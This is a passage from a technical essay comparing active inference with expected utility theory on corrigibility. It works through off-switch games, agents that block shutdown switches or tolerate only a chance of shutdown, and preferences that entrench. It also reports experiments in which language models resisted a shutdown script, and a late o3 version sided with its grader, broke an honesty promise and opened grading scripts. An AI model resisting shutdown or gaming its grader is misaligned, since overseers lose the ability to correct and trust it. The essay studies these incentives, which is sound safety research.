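
E[ max(U, 0) ] − max(E[U], 0)

This is the value of information again, with the human's decision in place of the forecast, so it is zero if the robot is already sure whether the plan is good.

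Suppose the plan is worth 10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad. The table gives the robot's expected utility for three levels of confidence, and for humans who always judge correctly or who make the wrong decision one time in five:

| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Act without asking | Defer to a perfect human | Defer to a human who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
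| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

In general, the robot defers if the human's error rate is lower than the probability it gives to the plan being bad. A robot that is 95% confident that its plan is good ignores a human who errs 20% of the time. If that confidence is justified, the human is better off. Milli and colleagues later showed that blind obedience isn't optimal for an agent with a good model. But if the true probability that the plan is good is 0.6, the robot's overconfidence leaves the human with an expected payoff of 2 instead of 4.

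*The Veto Variable* (2026) adds a condition that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised. If the robot can learn what the human wants in some other way, it may prefer to disable the switch, find out, and only then decide, because the human's use of the switch is just one source of that information. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites an extension by Garber and colleagues in which a robot with private information can resist shutdown even though it shares the human's goals.

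A more basic objection is that the robot must already be trying to satisfy the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* calls achieving this a difficult open problem and instead offers a way to make a corrigible version of any goal. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that robots that learn human values can fail Soares and colleagues' requirements when their reward function is wrong, even with the typical patches. People want a shutdown button for when everything else has failed, including the robot's beliefs about what people want.

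An active inference robot would behave similarly in this game. Suppose the robot that gives its plan a 0.6 probability of being good observes how the plan turns out. It learns whether the plan was good either by acting or by deferring to a perfect human, and this information is worth 0.673 nats. The epistemic values cancel, so the robot defers at any inverse temperature β. If the human errs 20% of the time, epistemic value makes the robot slightly less willing to defer, because a robot that has been switched off can't be sure that its plan was bad. Deferring then provides 0.258 nats less information than acting but two more units of utility, so the robot defers only if β is above 0.129.

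### A chance of shutdown that the agent leaves open

The incentive to protect goals carries over to active inference. Under the log translation, accepting the change from apples to pears raises the robot's G by 9β nats. An outcome with a tiny preference probability also carries a large penalty. If a modeller assigns preference probabilities of 0.99 to running and 0.01 to shutdown, G is 4.6 nats higher for certain shutdown than for certain running.

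A standard active inference agent may nevertheless do nothing to protect its goals. Modellers typically hold its preferences constant or assume they change in a known way, as *Multi-Agent Digital Twins for Strategic Decision-Making using Active Inference* (2026) notes. If the agent's model doesn't include the possibility that someone will edit its preferences, it can't plan to prevent this. *AGI Safety Literature Review* lists such ignorance among the ways to make agents safe, and gives the example of Q-learning, which behaves as if it will always act optimally in future. This safeguard no longer holds once the agent's model includes the engineers who can edit its preferences.

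Active inference and expected utility maximization diverge when shutdown is a matter of chance. Suppose an agent's preference distribution assigns probability 0.9 to running and 0.1 to shutdown. The agent can block its off switch and be certain to keep running, or leave the switch alone and accept a 10% chance of shutdown. If it leaves the switch alone, a hidden state, such as whether the overseers have found a fault, determines whether it is shut down, and the agent's model treats the outcome as something it will observe.

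| | Expected log preference | G |
|---|---|---|
| Certain running | −0.105 | 0.105 |
| 10% chance of shutdown | −0.325 | 0 |
| Certain shutdown | −2.303 | 2.303 |

An expected utility maximizer with these log preferences as its utilities blocks the switch. The active inference agent leaves the switch alone, because its predictions then match its preferences exactly. This is the same preference for lotteries as in the simplest case, with survival and shutdown in place of outcomes A and B. The active inference agent prefers any chance of shutdown up to about 26% to no chance.

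This is not deference, because the agent wants a 10% chance of shutdown whatever the reason for it. A ten-sided die that triggered shutdown on one face would satisfy it as well as a team of careful overseers. Once the agent knows that the overseers have decided to press the button, leaving the switch alone means certain shutdown, with a G of 2.303. If the agent has a device that blocks the switch nine times in ten, it uses that. Otherwise, it blocks the switch completely.

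Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a stricter standard called shutdown instructability. The agent must follow a shutdown instruction and keep the human informed enough to give one when it would help. An agent that merely tolerates some background risk of shutdown doesn't meet this standard.

### What the agent's tolerance depends on

The scale of preferences matters most. Let running have a utility of 1 and shutdown 0. The agent's ideal chance of shutdown is then the preference probability of shutdown, which falls quickly as β rises:

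| Inverse temperature | Ideal chance of shutdown | Highest chance it prefers to none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 65% |
| 2.2 | 10% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.012% |

An agent with strong preferences therefore has almost as strong an incentive to keep running as an expected utility maximizer does. Designers usually want strong preferences, since agents with weak ones perform their tasks poorly.

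The result also depends on how the modeller describes the outcomes. Suppose β stays at 2.2, but the modeller splits running into three outcomes, one for each of three equally likely tasks the agent might be given, and each has a utility of 1. The preference probability of shutdown falls from 10% to 3.6%, and the agent now prefers certain running, which has a G of 0.036, to a 10% chance of shutdown, which has a G of 0.041. If the modeller instead distinguishes three kinds of shutdown and only one kind of running, the ideal chance of shutdown rises to 25%. The utilities of running and shutdown are the same in all three descriptions, so the expected utility maximizer blocks the switch in each case.

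As with other lotteries, the result depends on where chance enters the model. If the switch fires at random from a state the agent already knows, the 10% chance has an ambiguity of 0.325 nats. Its G is then 0.325 instead of 0, and the active inference agent blocks the switch too.

A designer also has to choose the target distribution. Copying the balanced bonus for the shutdown button, the obvious choice, would give an active inference agent a reason to cause presses, which Soares and colleagues wanted to rule out. Suppose the preference distribution gives 0.49 to "press, then shutdown", 0.49 to "no press, keep running", and 0.01 to each of the two ways of disobeying. The agent shuts down after a press, as it should. An expected utility maximizer with these log preferences is indifferent to whether the press happens, but the active inference agent prefers a 50% chance of a press. If the overseers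 would press the button 10% of the time, G is 0.388, and if the agent can raise this to 50%, G falls to 0.020.

The designer could avoid this by matching the target to the overseers' actual rate, with 0.882 for no press and 0.098 for a press. Leaving the overseers alone then gives the lowest possible G. But the designer would have to know in advance how often the overseers will need the button. If the agent has more faults than expected, the overseers will need to press the button more often, and the agent will have a reason to make presses rarer.

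Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, found a related effect in simulations. Their agents had to reach the opposite corner of a nine-square grid, with preferences defined over squares. Some agents had only a final goal, and others also had an intermediate goal for each step. After a while, the agents without intermediate goals assigned a low risk to sequences of actions that didn't reach the corner, because they had rarely tried these sequences and hadn't learned where the actions led.

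If the goal square has a preference probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight has 0.01, ending up in a particular wrong square for certain has a risk of 4.61. Being equally likely to end up in any of the eight wrong squares has a risk of only 2.53, though it is just as sure to fail. An expected utility maximizer would be indifferent between the two. Torresan and colleagues note that variational free energy partly offsets this effect by penalizing the unfamiliar sequences, but some of these still ranked above sequences that worked. An agent that expects certain shutdown could favour an untried action for the same reason, so it might become least predictable when its overseers step in.

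### Does minimizing surprise make an agent corrigible?

Very little work applies active inference to corrigibility. Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, claims that the drive to minimize surprise "promotes corrigibility and responsiveness to corrective feedback". Wen proposes a hierarchy of agents built on language models. Each agent states its beliefs and preferences in ordinary language, and preferences pass down from higher agents to lower ones, with human values at the top.

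Wen offers no proof or experiment for the claim, and describes the paper's predictions as hypothetical. Minimizing surprise could just as well have the opposite effect, because a correction surprises an agent that expects to succeed at its task, and the agent can avoid such surprises by learning from the correction or by preventing it. *Active Inference as a formalisation of instrumental convergence* takes the less hopeful view. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same means, such as resources and survival, and active inference agents seek surroundings that they prefer and can predict. Wen also expects self-preservation to emerge, and suggests that researchers watch for survival strategies in obsolete agents facing replacement.

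A better argument for Wen's design is that people could read the agents' goals. *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI* similarly argues that goals in active inference are beliefs about preferences, so an agent that stores its beliefs explicitly will also store its goals explicitly. Readable goals would help overseers decide when to intervene, but they wouldn't give the agent a reason to let them. Wen also acknowledges that a model may learn to produce safe-sounding language that has little to do with what it does. A programmer can also write an expected utility maximizer's utility function explicitly, so readable goals don't favour either theory.

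### Preferences that an agent learns

Torresan and colleagues point out that active inference agents generally can't learn what they should do, so a designer has to specify the preference distribution in advance, much like a reward function. But in the frozen lake study, Sajid and colleagues also tested agents that began with no preferences and learned them from experience. Such an agent keeps a count for each outcome, starting at 1, and adds to it each time the outcome occurs. An outcome's preference probability is its count divided by the total of all the counts.

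Each agent came to prefer the outcome it kept reaching, which was the hole for some and the frisbee for others. Sajid and colleagues write that an agent that kept falling into the hole concludes, "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". When the agents could also learn about the lake, they explored it at first, but after five trials they went straight to the hole. Sajid and colleagues count this as success because the agent has found a consistent way of life, though they grant that it is undesirable for anyone who wanted the frisbee.

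The counts show how such a preference strengthens. With three possible scores (good, bad and neutral), each starts with a preference probability of 1/3. After five episodes that end in the hole, the bad score has a count of 6 out of 8, or 0.75. After fifty, it has 51 out of 53, or 0.96. An overseer would then have to arrange fifty episodes that end with the frisbee to make the two outcomes equally attractive. The agent won't go there by itself, because each visit to the hole strengthens the preference that leads to the next one.

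How firmly agents settle on their preferences depends on how often their environment changes. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) gave agents a larger frozen lake and changed its layout at different rates. When the layout never changed, agents settled into a small area and grew more confident that they preferred it. When it changed every 20 steps, their preferences stayed uncertain and they explored the most. When it changed at every step, they went back to satisfying their preferences, heading for one of two favourite places regardless of the layout. In a three-dimensional version, agents learned to prefer looking at grey walls, and those that started next to a wall stayed there.

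The researchers say that letting the agent form its own preferences removes "the only clear communication channel" through which a designer can control it, and that the method would be unsuitable for self-driving cars. They also report that agents kept exploring when the accumulated counts were erased, so a designer with access to the counts can undo an entrenched preference. But an agent with no settled preferences, though open to new experience, isn't necessarily open to instructions.

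Other designs let the agent's preferences change as it runs. *Multi-Agent Digital Twins* uses a separate learning program to send the agent a new preference distribution as data arrive. Whoever controls that program can correct the agent's goals without changing its model of the world. Alternatively, the designer can fix a preference for some reward signal and let the agent learn which states produce it. Da Costa and colleagues warn that an agent that misjudges which state it is in will credit the reward to the wrong states.

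Agents could also resist changing their minds. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) extends the preference distribution to the agent's own beliefs and adds a penalty for each update, equal to the KL divergence from the old belief to the new one. The paper models how beliefs change, but the same penalty would matter for corrigibility if the belief were about what the agent's overseers want. An agent that is 90% sure its overseers want apples would incur a penalty of 0.511 nats for moving to 50%. If the new belief would improve its choices by less than that, the agent would do better by its own standard to update less than the evidence supports.

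The off-switch robot and the hole-seeking agent both treat their goals as something to learn, but they learn from different evidence. The robot learns from the human's decisions, so a decision to stop it is evidence about what it should pursue. The hole-seeking agent learns from its own behaviour, so an overseer's wishes matter only if they change what happens to it. One could build the robot's kind of learning into active inference by making the human's wishes a hidden state and giving a high preference probability to outcomes that satisfy the human. This would reproduce the off-switch game along with its weaknesses. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) considers pairs in which the person and the machine each have a preference distribution, and notes that these need to be aligned for the machine to act in the person's interests.

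### Stable goals or stable revision

Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, has objected to theories of agency that let goals change, arguing that safety requires stable goals. The hole-seeking agents support his objection. Inspecting their preferences at the start would have revealed nothing wrong, and nothing about their preferences fifty episodes later. If an agent's goals can drift, evidence that it is safe today may not show that it will be safe later.

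One reply is that a stable process of revision may matter more than stable goals. The apple robot resists its engineers because its goals are stable. A fixed goal is safe only if the designers got it right the first time. According to this reply, designers need to be able to rely on who can change the agent's goals and in response to what.

The reply still requires stability, but in a different part of the agent. In the off-switch game, the robot's estimate of what the human wants can change, but its aim of satisfying the human can't. The robot would have the usual reason to resist an engineer who tried to replace that aim. Gillen's concern therefore applies to the process of revision, which has to stay intact through everything the agent learns and does.

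A stable process for revising preferences isn't enough either. The hole-seeking agents revised theirs by a fixed rule, adding to a count each time an outcome occurred. They developed preferences their designers didn't want because the rule's inputs didn't include the designers' goals.

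## Evidence from trained AI systems

The designer of a robot like the apple picker chooses its utility function or preference distribution. Developers train a language model to predict text and then to be useful, without writing either one into it. Whether such a system behaves like an expected utility maximizer, an active inference agent or neither is therefore an empirical question.

### A training objective that fits both theories

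In fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the original model gives response x, π(x) the probability that the fine-tuned model gives it, r(x) the reward, and τ the strength of the penalty. Training then maximizes

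J(π) = E[ r(x) ] − τ × KL[ π ‖ π₀ ]

The best possible π is the original model reweighted by the exponential of reward divided by penalty strength:

π\*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/τ) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof, which comes down to three lines:

J(π) = −τ × E[ ln π(x) − ln π₀(x) − r(x)/τ ]

= −τ × E[ ln π(x) − ln π\*(x) − ln Z ]

= −τ × KL[ π ‖ π\* ] + τ × ln Z

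The last term is the same for every π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*. Suppose the original model replies politely 20% of the time and rudely 80%, and the reward is 1 for a polite reply and 0 for a rude one. The optimum is then polite 65% of the time with τ = 0.5 and 99.98% of the time with τ = 0.1.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret π₀ as a prior, exp(r(x)/τ) as the evidence and π\* as the updated belief. As in control as inference, the "evidence" is the assumption that the model is optimal. They argue this view explains why the penalty is needed. Without it, the best model would give only the highest-scoring response, and researchers have seen models trained on reward alone become repetitive and less fluent. Methods that match a target distribution without maximizing reward also work well, so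 Korbak and colleagues attribute the success of fine-tuning to this matching. They acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain some regularities in training, such as reward rising roughly with the square root of the divergence.

Active inference has an objective of the same form as the fine-tuning objective. Sweeney and colleagues describe choosing among actions as minimizing the average G plus 1/γ times the divergence from habit. Replacing −G with reward, and 1/γ with τ, gives the fine-tuning objective, with the original model in place of habit. An expected utility theorist can describe the same objective as maximizing expected reward minus a penalty for changing the model.

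The fine-tuning objective has no term for epistemic value, though. It rewards entropy only in the model's own choice of words, which reveals nothing about a hidden state. Suppose a user asks for directions to Cambridge and is equally likely to mean the English city or the American one. Asking which one provides 0.693 nats of information and leads to better directions, so training can favour asking. If the user only wants to know how to spell Cambridge, asking still provides 0.693 nats but earns no reward. An agent that minimizes G would still count that information in favour of asking. Developers could add a term for information gain to the reward.

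Real training may also stop far from the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that training with an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training early at the same KL divergence. A model also doesn't necessarily pursue the objective it was trained on, so we have to look at how models behave as well.

### Do the models' choices fit expected utility?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some randomness in the choices. The larger the model, the better its utilities predicted choices left out of the fit. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which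 the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Both theories predict preferences without cycles, because both give every option a single score. Lotteries are a better test because the two theories value them differently. An expected utility maximizer values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, while an active inference agent that expects to see the result adds the lottery's entropy divided by β. Mazeika and colleagues found that the gap between a lottery's fitted utility and the average utility of its prizes shrank as models became more capable. The same was true when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with the winner of a future election.

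This result only mildly favours expected utility theory, because an active inference agent with strong preferences would also have a small gap. Mazeika and colleagues report the average size of the gap but not its direction, which would separate the theories. If models value lotteries above the average value of their prizes, and by more when the entropy is higher, that would be evidence for active inference. Gaps in both directions would look more like noise.

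The choices were also hypothetical. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. Some of the models studied, such as GPT-4o, are now old, so the trends are more informative than the percentages.

To study changes in values, Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. They measured how the model's utility for such a future varied with the strength of the preference it would lose. Larger models were more averse to losing strong preferences. Both theories predict this aversion, for the same reason that the apple robot resists a change to pears. Mazeika and colleagues add that their results do not show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

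### How well do language models explore?

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a fixed number of queries to find the best solution to a hidden problem. In HillSearch, the models looked for the highest point of a curve with many moderate peaks and one tall, narrow one. In TreeSearch, some branches started well and then stalled, while others started badly and ended with the highest rewards. In MaxSatSearch, the models set true-or-false variables to satisfy hidden conditions, and a high score depended on one combination that the other conditions gave no clues about.

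Only the best solution found counted towards the score. The researchers compared the models with programs a few lines long. The one for HillSearch spends 80% of its queries on points spread across the whole range and the rest near the best point so far. The table gives scores as a share of the maximum, for one instance of each problem:

| Problem | Queries | GPT-5 | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|
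| HillSearch | 36 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| HillSearch | 48 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| TreeSearch | 36 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| TreeSearch | 60 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| MaxSatSearch | 36 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| MaxSatSearch | 48 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

Tests on 50 instances of each problem confirmed the overall pattern. Models often settled on an early solution and spent their remaining queries close to it. JafariRaviz and colleagues also proved that, on these problems, dividing the queries among separate attempts can't beat the best possible single attempt. Dividing them still helped the models, so their single attempts must have been far from optimal.

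An expected utility maximizer that planned well would have explored more than the models did, because a bad early query wastes only that query. The lack of exploration is somewhat stronger evidence against active inference, since a reward for information should push even a poor planner towards unexplored places. The models behaved more like agents that seek reward and plan badly.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated gathering information from using it. In its task, one of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time, and the other three 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in some rounds, and then names the biased one. Only the final answer earns points.

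The best possible player succeeds in 67.8% of games, and 46 people averaged about 61%. People lost 1.5 percentage points through their choice of buttons and 5.8 through their use of the results. Eight language models with extended reasoning, which lets a model write out long chains of thought before answering, lost more through their choice of buttons (5.1 points) than through their use of the results (2.9 points).

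The two theories recommend the same button presses in this task, even though the only benefit of a press is its epistemic value. Guiomar and colleagues calculated that the best strategy is always to press the available button most likely to be the biased one. That button also provides the most information about which one is biased. If one button has a 0.7 probability of being biased and the others 0.1 each, pressing the first provides 0.091 nats and pressing any of the others provides 0.034. The models' poor choice of buttons therefore counts against both theories as descriptions of what the models do.

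Training may explain some of this. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) observes that when agents earn 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, they direct every action at that reward. *Learning to Explore* (2026) adds a reward for exploring, but only when what the agent finds makes success more likely, and discounts that reward for delay. This is closer to the value of information than to epistemic value. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) builds G into a conversational system, which scores possible replies partly by how much they would reveal about the user. Developers can evidently build in either incentive, but that doesn't show which one a language model has by default.

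Language models that explore poorly can still be useful. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, found that language models did worse than simple linear regression at picking the best option from past data, but helped by suggesting what to try when there were very many options with meaningful descriptions. All these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may explore better.

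### Shutdown

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of questions. Partway through, a message warned each model that its next request for a question would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions, and some leading models did. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts this as evidence that some systems resist in some situations, but argues that most of the results for the other twelve models might count against widespread resistance.

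Either theory can accommodate both kinds of model by attributing different goals to them. *Active Inference as a formalisation of instrumental convergence* does predict in advance that agents counteract surprising disturbances. But a shutdown may not be surprising for a model that has learned to expect it, so the prediction for shutdowns depends on what the model has learned.

The experiment also doesn't test the case where the theories make different predictions. The script was certain to run, and an active inference agent tolerates only a chance of shutdown, not certain shutdown. Researchers could tell the model that the script would probably or probably not run, giving a different probability in each trial. If the model blocked the script at a 50% chance but not at a 10% chance, and blocking was equally easy, its behavior would fit active inference better than expected utility maximization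 with utilities only for running and shutdown.

### Models that side with their grader

When a grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that shares the developers' aims. Both earn the same reward, so the formula for the optimum doesn't determine which one training will produce. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed.

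Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain behaviour and developers who want the opposite. For the other, they swapped the grader's and developers' preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. If each copy favours the behaviour its grader supposedly rewards, the model is seeking the grader's approval. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please graders, users or developers. On short programming tasks, it identified the right target each time.

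They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete the work only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Describing the first grader instead of the second therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version and by 2 in the early one. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though its strength varied between tests.

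Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, the average shift towards the grader's wishes rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The experiment comes close to the hardest test of a theory because it changes the situation. The late version of o3 changed its behaviour with its beliefs about the grader, which counts against the idea that it was only repeating habits. But the results fit both theories, since an agent of either kind that wanted the grader's approval would change its behaviour when it learned that the grader wanted something else. Neither theory would have predicted that training would make approval the goal.

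Højmark and colleagues also leave open whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. This matters for safety because a model that seeks approval as a means has no reason to continue once graders lose power over it. Some versions of o3 also opened the grading script in up to a third of runs on some tests. This is information-seeking, but an expected utility maximizer would do it too, because the information helps it get a high score.

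### Prediction in a feedback loop

In the 2023 post *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit begins with models that only predict. During training, a language model reduces its prediction error by improving its model of text, which corresponds to perception in active inference. Its outputs also change the world's text, because people publish them, follow their advice and repeat their phrases. If that text becomes training data, prediction error can also fall because the world has come to match the model.

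For example, a model might find a good way to explain a formula. People learn the explanation and use it in papers and blogs. When the next model trains on this writing, the computation that produced the explanation predicts the text well, so training strengthens that computation. This can happen without anyone giving the model a goal.

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, describe three ways the loop could close: new models train on the published outputs of old ones, developers fine-tune models on conversations with users, or a model learns continuously from its interactions. They expect tighter loops to make models more aware of themselves and more inclined to change the world to fit their predictions. In his post, Kulveit calls it "borderline obvious" that models can affect the text they learn from, but he describes the consequences of closing the loop as speculative.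 In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), he again asks what would follow if the loop closed.

Pezzulo and colleagues object that living things learn their models through purposeful action, which gives them a basic understanding and a sense that things matter, while language models learn from text that others wrote. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this is a difference of degree and may mostly disappear as language models get tighter feedback on the effects of their actions.

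A more serious difficulty is that lowering prediction error differs from lowering expected free energy. The post acknowledges that active inference in humans usually assumes fixed priors, which are beliefs that work like wants. A predictive model in a loop has no separate preference distribution and no reward for gaining information. It could reduce its errors by making the world's text more repetitive, which is a version of the dark room problem. The argument therefore supports a tendency to act to confirm predictions, which is only part of active inference.

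The argument doesn't rule out expected utility theory either. Under the log translation, a system that makes text more predictable acts as if its utility were the log probability it gives to that text. Kulveit warns against saying that such a model "wants" anything, and adds that the utility-maximizing frame may not be the best way to describe it. This caution is reasonable when applied to how the system works inside, but the system's behaviour could fit either description.

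Højmark and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, where the feedback loop is already closed because a model's outputs determine how it changes. But that loop selects for reward instead of accurate prediction, so their results neither confirm nor refute Kulveit's forecast.

### A direct test

No study from 2026 seems to have tested the two theories against each other on a language model. *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It proposes fitting active inference models to AI systems of any kind, much as psychiatrists fit them to patients, to infer the systems' beliefs and preferences. Its worked example is a simulated T-maze agent that already runs on active inference, so it can't show whether the method would describe a language model better than expected utility theory does.

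Researchers could adapt the experiment with the face-down card, in which a participant can pay to learn something useless. They could give a language model a programming task and let it open a file that it knows is irrelevant to the task, but only if it loses a few points from its final score. An active inference agent would give up a few points to see the file, while an expected utility maximizer that cares only about points would not.

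The researchers would have to disguise the test's purpose. When Højmark and colleagues stated a grader's preferences openly, some models recognized that they were being tested and chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted. A model that opened the file to please an evaluator would be seeking reward, even though it looked curious.

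## Proposals for a single framework

A direct test could show which theory describes a particular agent better, but a broader theory might still contain both. Researchers have proposed several such theories. Most of them express the two theories in the same mathematics, so we should ask whether any of them predicts behaviour that neither theory predicts alone.

### Expected loss plus a penalty

Sweeney and colleagues show that active inference, expected utility theory and several related frameworks fit one formula. The agent chooses a probability distribution p over its options x to minimize

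E[ L(x) ] + (1/γ) × KL[ p ‖ p₀ ]

The solution is p\*(x) = p₀(x) × exp(−γL(x)) / Z, where L(x) is the loss from option x and p₀ is a prior, such as the agent's habits. It has the same form as the optimum for fine-tuning a language model.

Active inference uses G as the loss. To get from there to expected utility, we can split G into three parts and remove two of them:

G(a) = −E[ ln C(o) ] − H[ Q(o | a) ] + E[ H[ P(o | s) ] ]

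The parts are minus the pragmatic value, minus the entropy of the predicted observations, and the ambiguity. For the animal choosing between a clear burrow and a draughty one, the scores are:

| | Clear burrow | Draughty burrow |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 0.548 | 0.916 |
| Without ambiguity | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Without ambiguity or entropy | 0.916 | 0.916 |

Removing the ambiguity leaves only the risk, and the agent can still prefer a lottery to any of its prizes. Removing the entropy as well leaves minus the expected utility, under the log translation. Finally, letting γ go to infinity removes the influence of habit. If the walker's loss is minus expected utility and the walker's habit is to carry the umbrella one day in ten, the walker carries it 23% of the time with γ = 1 and 99.96% with γ = 10.

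Sweeney and colleagues conclude that the frameworks have similar structures but are "not formally identical", because their losses, priors and penalties differ. The formula can also fit almost any pattern of choices, because for any p that gives positive probability to the same options as p₀, the loss −(1/γ) × ln(p/p₀) makes p the solution. As with the complete class theorem, a theorist can get predictions from the formula only by fixing its inputs before seeing the choices.

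The review also explains how information can count as utility. Suppose a forecaster who assigns probability q to the true state receives a utility of ln q. An observation then raises the forecaster's expected utility by exactly the information gained. Epistemic value is therefore the value of information for an agent whose only task is forecasting under this rule. Sweeney and colleagues stress that this utility is separate from the agent's utility for outcomes.

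### Utility with limited deliberation

In the information-theoretic bounded rationality of Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, an agent has a utility function and a prior distribution over its options. Deliberating moves it away from the prior, and it loses 1/β units of utility for every nat of change. Deciding how long to deliberate could itself take endless deliberation. According to Sweeney and colleagues, Ortega and Braun avoid this by modelling the agent as playing a game against Nature, which sets how much utility the agent loses by deliberating further and can end the deliberation at any time.

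Kuhn uses this theory as a bridge from expected utility to active inference. When the agent sees the state, the score of an action is

F(a) = E[ U(s) ] − (1/β) × KL[ Q(s | a) ‖ P(s | a) ]

P is the distribution before deliberation and Q the one after it. The distribution that gives the highest score is

P\*(s | a) = P(s | a) × exp(β × U(s)) / Z

Kuhn treats P\* as the agent's preference distribution. Solving this equation for U and substituting the result into the score gives

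F(a) = (1/β) × ( ln Z − KL[ Q(s | a) ‖ P\*(s | a) ] )

If P\* and Z are the same for every action, the agent should minimize the divergence between what it expects and what it prefers. When there are no hidden states, that divergence is G, so the agent should choose the same action under both theories.

Kuhn assumes that P\* doesn't depend on the action, as in active inference, and treats Z as a constant. Both hold if the agent starts from the same prediction whatever it does, but that is an odd starting point for choosing between actions. If the prediction does depend on the action, and the agent can move all the way to P\*, the divergence is zero for every action and the score is (ln Z)/β. We can compare the two versions on the earlier choice between a utility of 1 for certain and an even chance of 1.2 or 0:

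| β | (ln Z)/β for the sure thing | (ln Z)/β for the lottery | Choice by (ln Z)/β | Choice by G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.770 | Sure thing | Lottery |
| 10 | 1 | 1.131 | Lottery | Sure thing |

The choices are opposite at both values of β. An agent that maximizes (ln Z)/β reasons as if deliberation could improve its luck, like the agent in Levine's example that takes a risky action and assumes it will succeed.

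When there are hidden states, Kuhn applies the same steps to states and observations together. This gives a slightly different theory, whose objective is the free energy of the expected future, which equals G minus the ambiguity. Kuhn thinks active inference has the stronger first principles, but adds that researchers still disagree about which objective follows from them.

Bounded rationality makes a prediction that the other two theories don't make by themselves. β represents how much the agent can deliberate, so time pressure should lower it. Under Kuhn's version, people in a hurry should tend to take the lottery, and people with time to think should take the sure thing. The version with (ln Z)/β predicts the reverse. Neither expected utility theory nor active inference with a fixed β predicts any change. An experimenter could offer the same gambles with two seconds or one minute to decide.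 Careless choices would only move the results towards an even split, so the result to look for is the majority switching from one option to the other.

### Matching a target

Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, propose a single objective for perceiving and acting. Friston is one of the co-authors. The agent minimizes

KL[ p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z) ]

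Here x stands for everything the agent senses, and z for variables such as its beliefs, its actions or the parameters of its model. The distribution p describes what actually happens, and the target τ is both the agent's model of the world and its preferences. Perception changes the agent's beliefs to fit what it senses, while action changes what it senses to fit the target.

If the agent can't influence its senses, the divergence equals variational free energy plus a constant. If it can, the same objective can produce several kinds of exploration, depending on what z includes. The agent seeks information about any hidden states or model parameters in z, and if z includes actions, it can seek empowerment, which is influence over what it will sense later.

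*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) splits the objective into a reward term and a bound on the information gained. The bound depends on the target, so the modeller's choice of target determines whether the agent seeks information. In the example of the coin under the cup, seeing either face has a log preference 0.5 lower than seeing the closed cup. If the target links what the agent sees to how the coin landed, lifting the cup lowers both the divergence and G by 0.193. If the target treats the two as independent, lifting the cup raises the divergence by 0.5.

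Hafner and colleagues recover expected utility in two ways. The first makes the preferences strong enough to outweigh the entropy. The second includes the agent's actual behaviour in the target, so that τ(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)), where r is the reward. The two p's then cancel, and the divergence equals minus the expected reward. But this works only if the target's values don't have to add up to one. If they do, any guaranteed outcome matches its own target perfectly, so guaranteed rewards of 1 and 5 both give a divergence of 0. This target also changes whenever the agent's behaviour does, so it is not a fixed description of what the agent wants.

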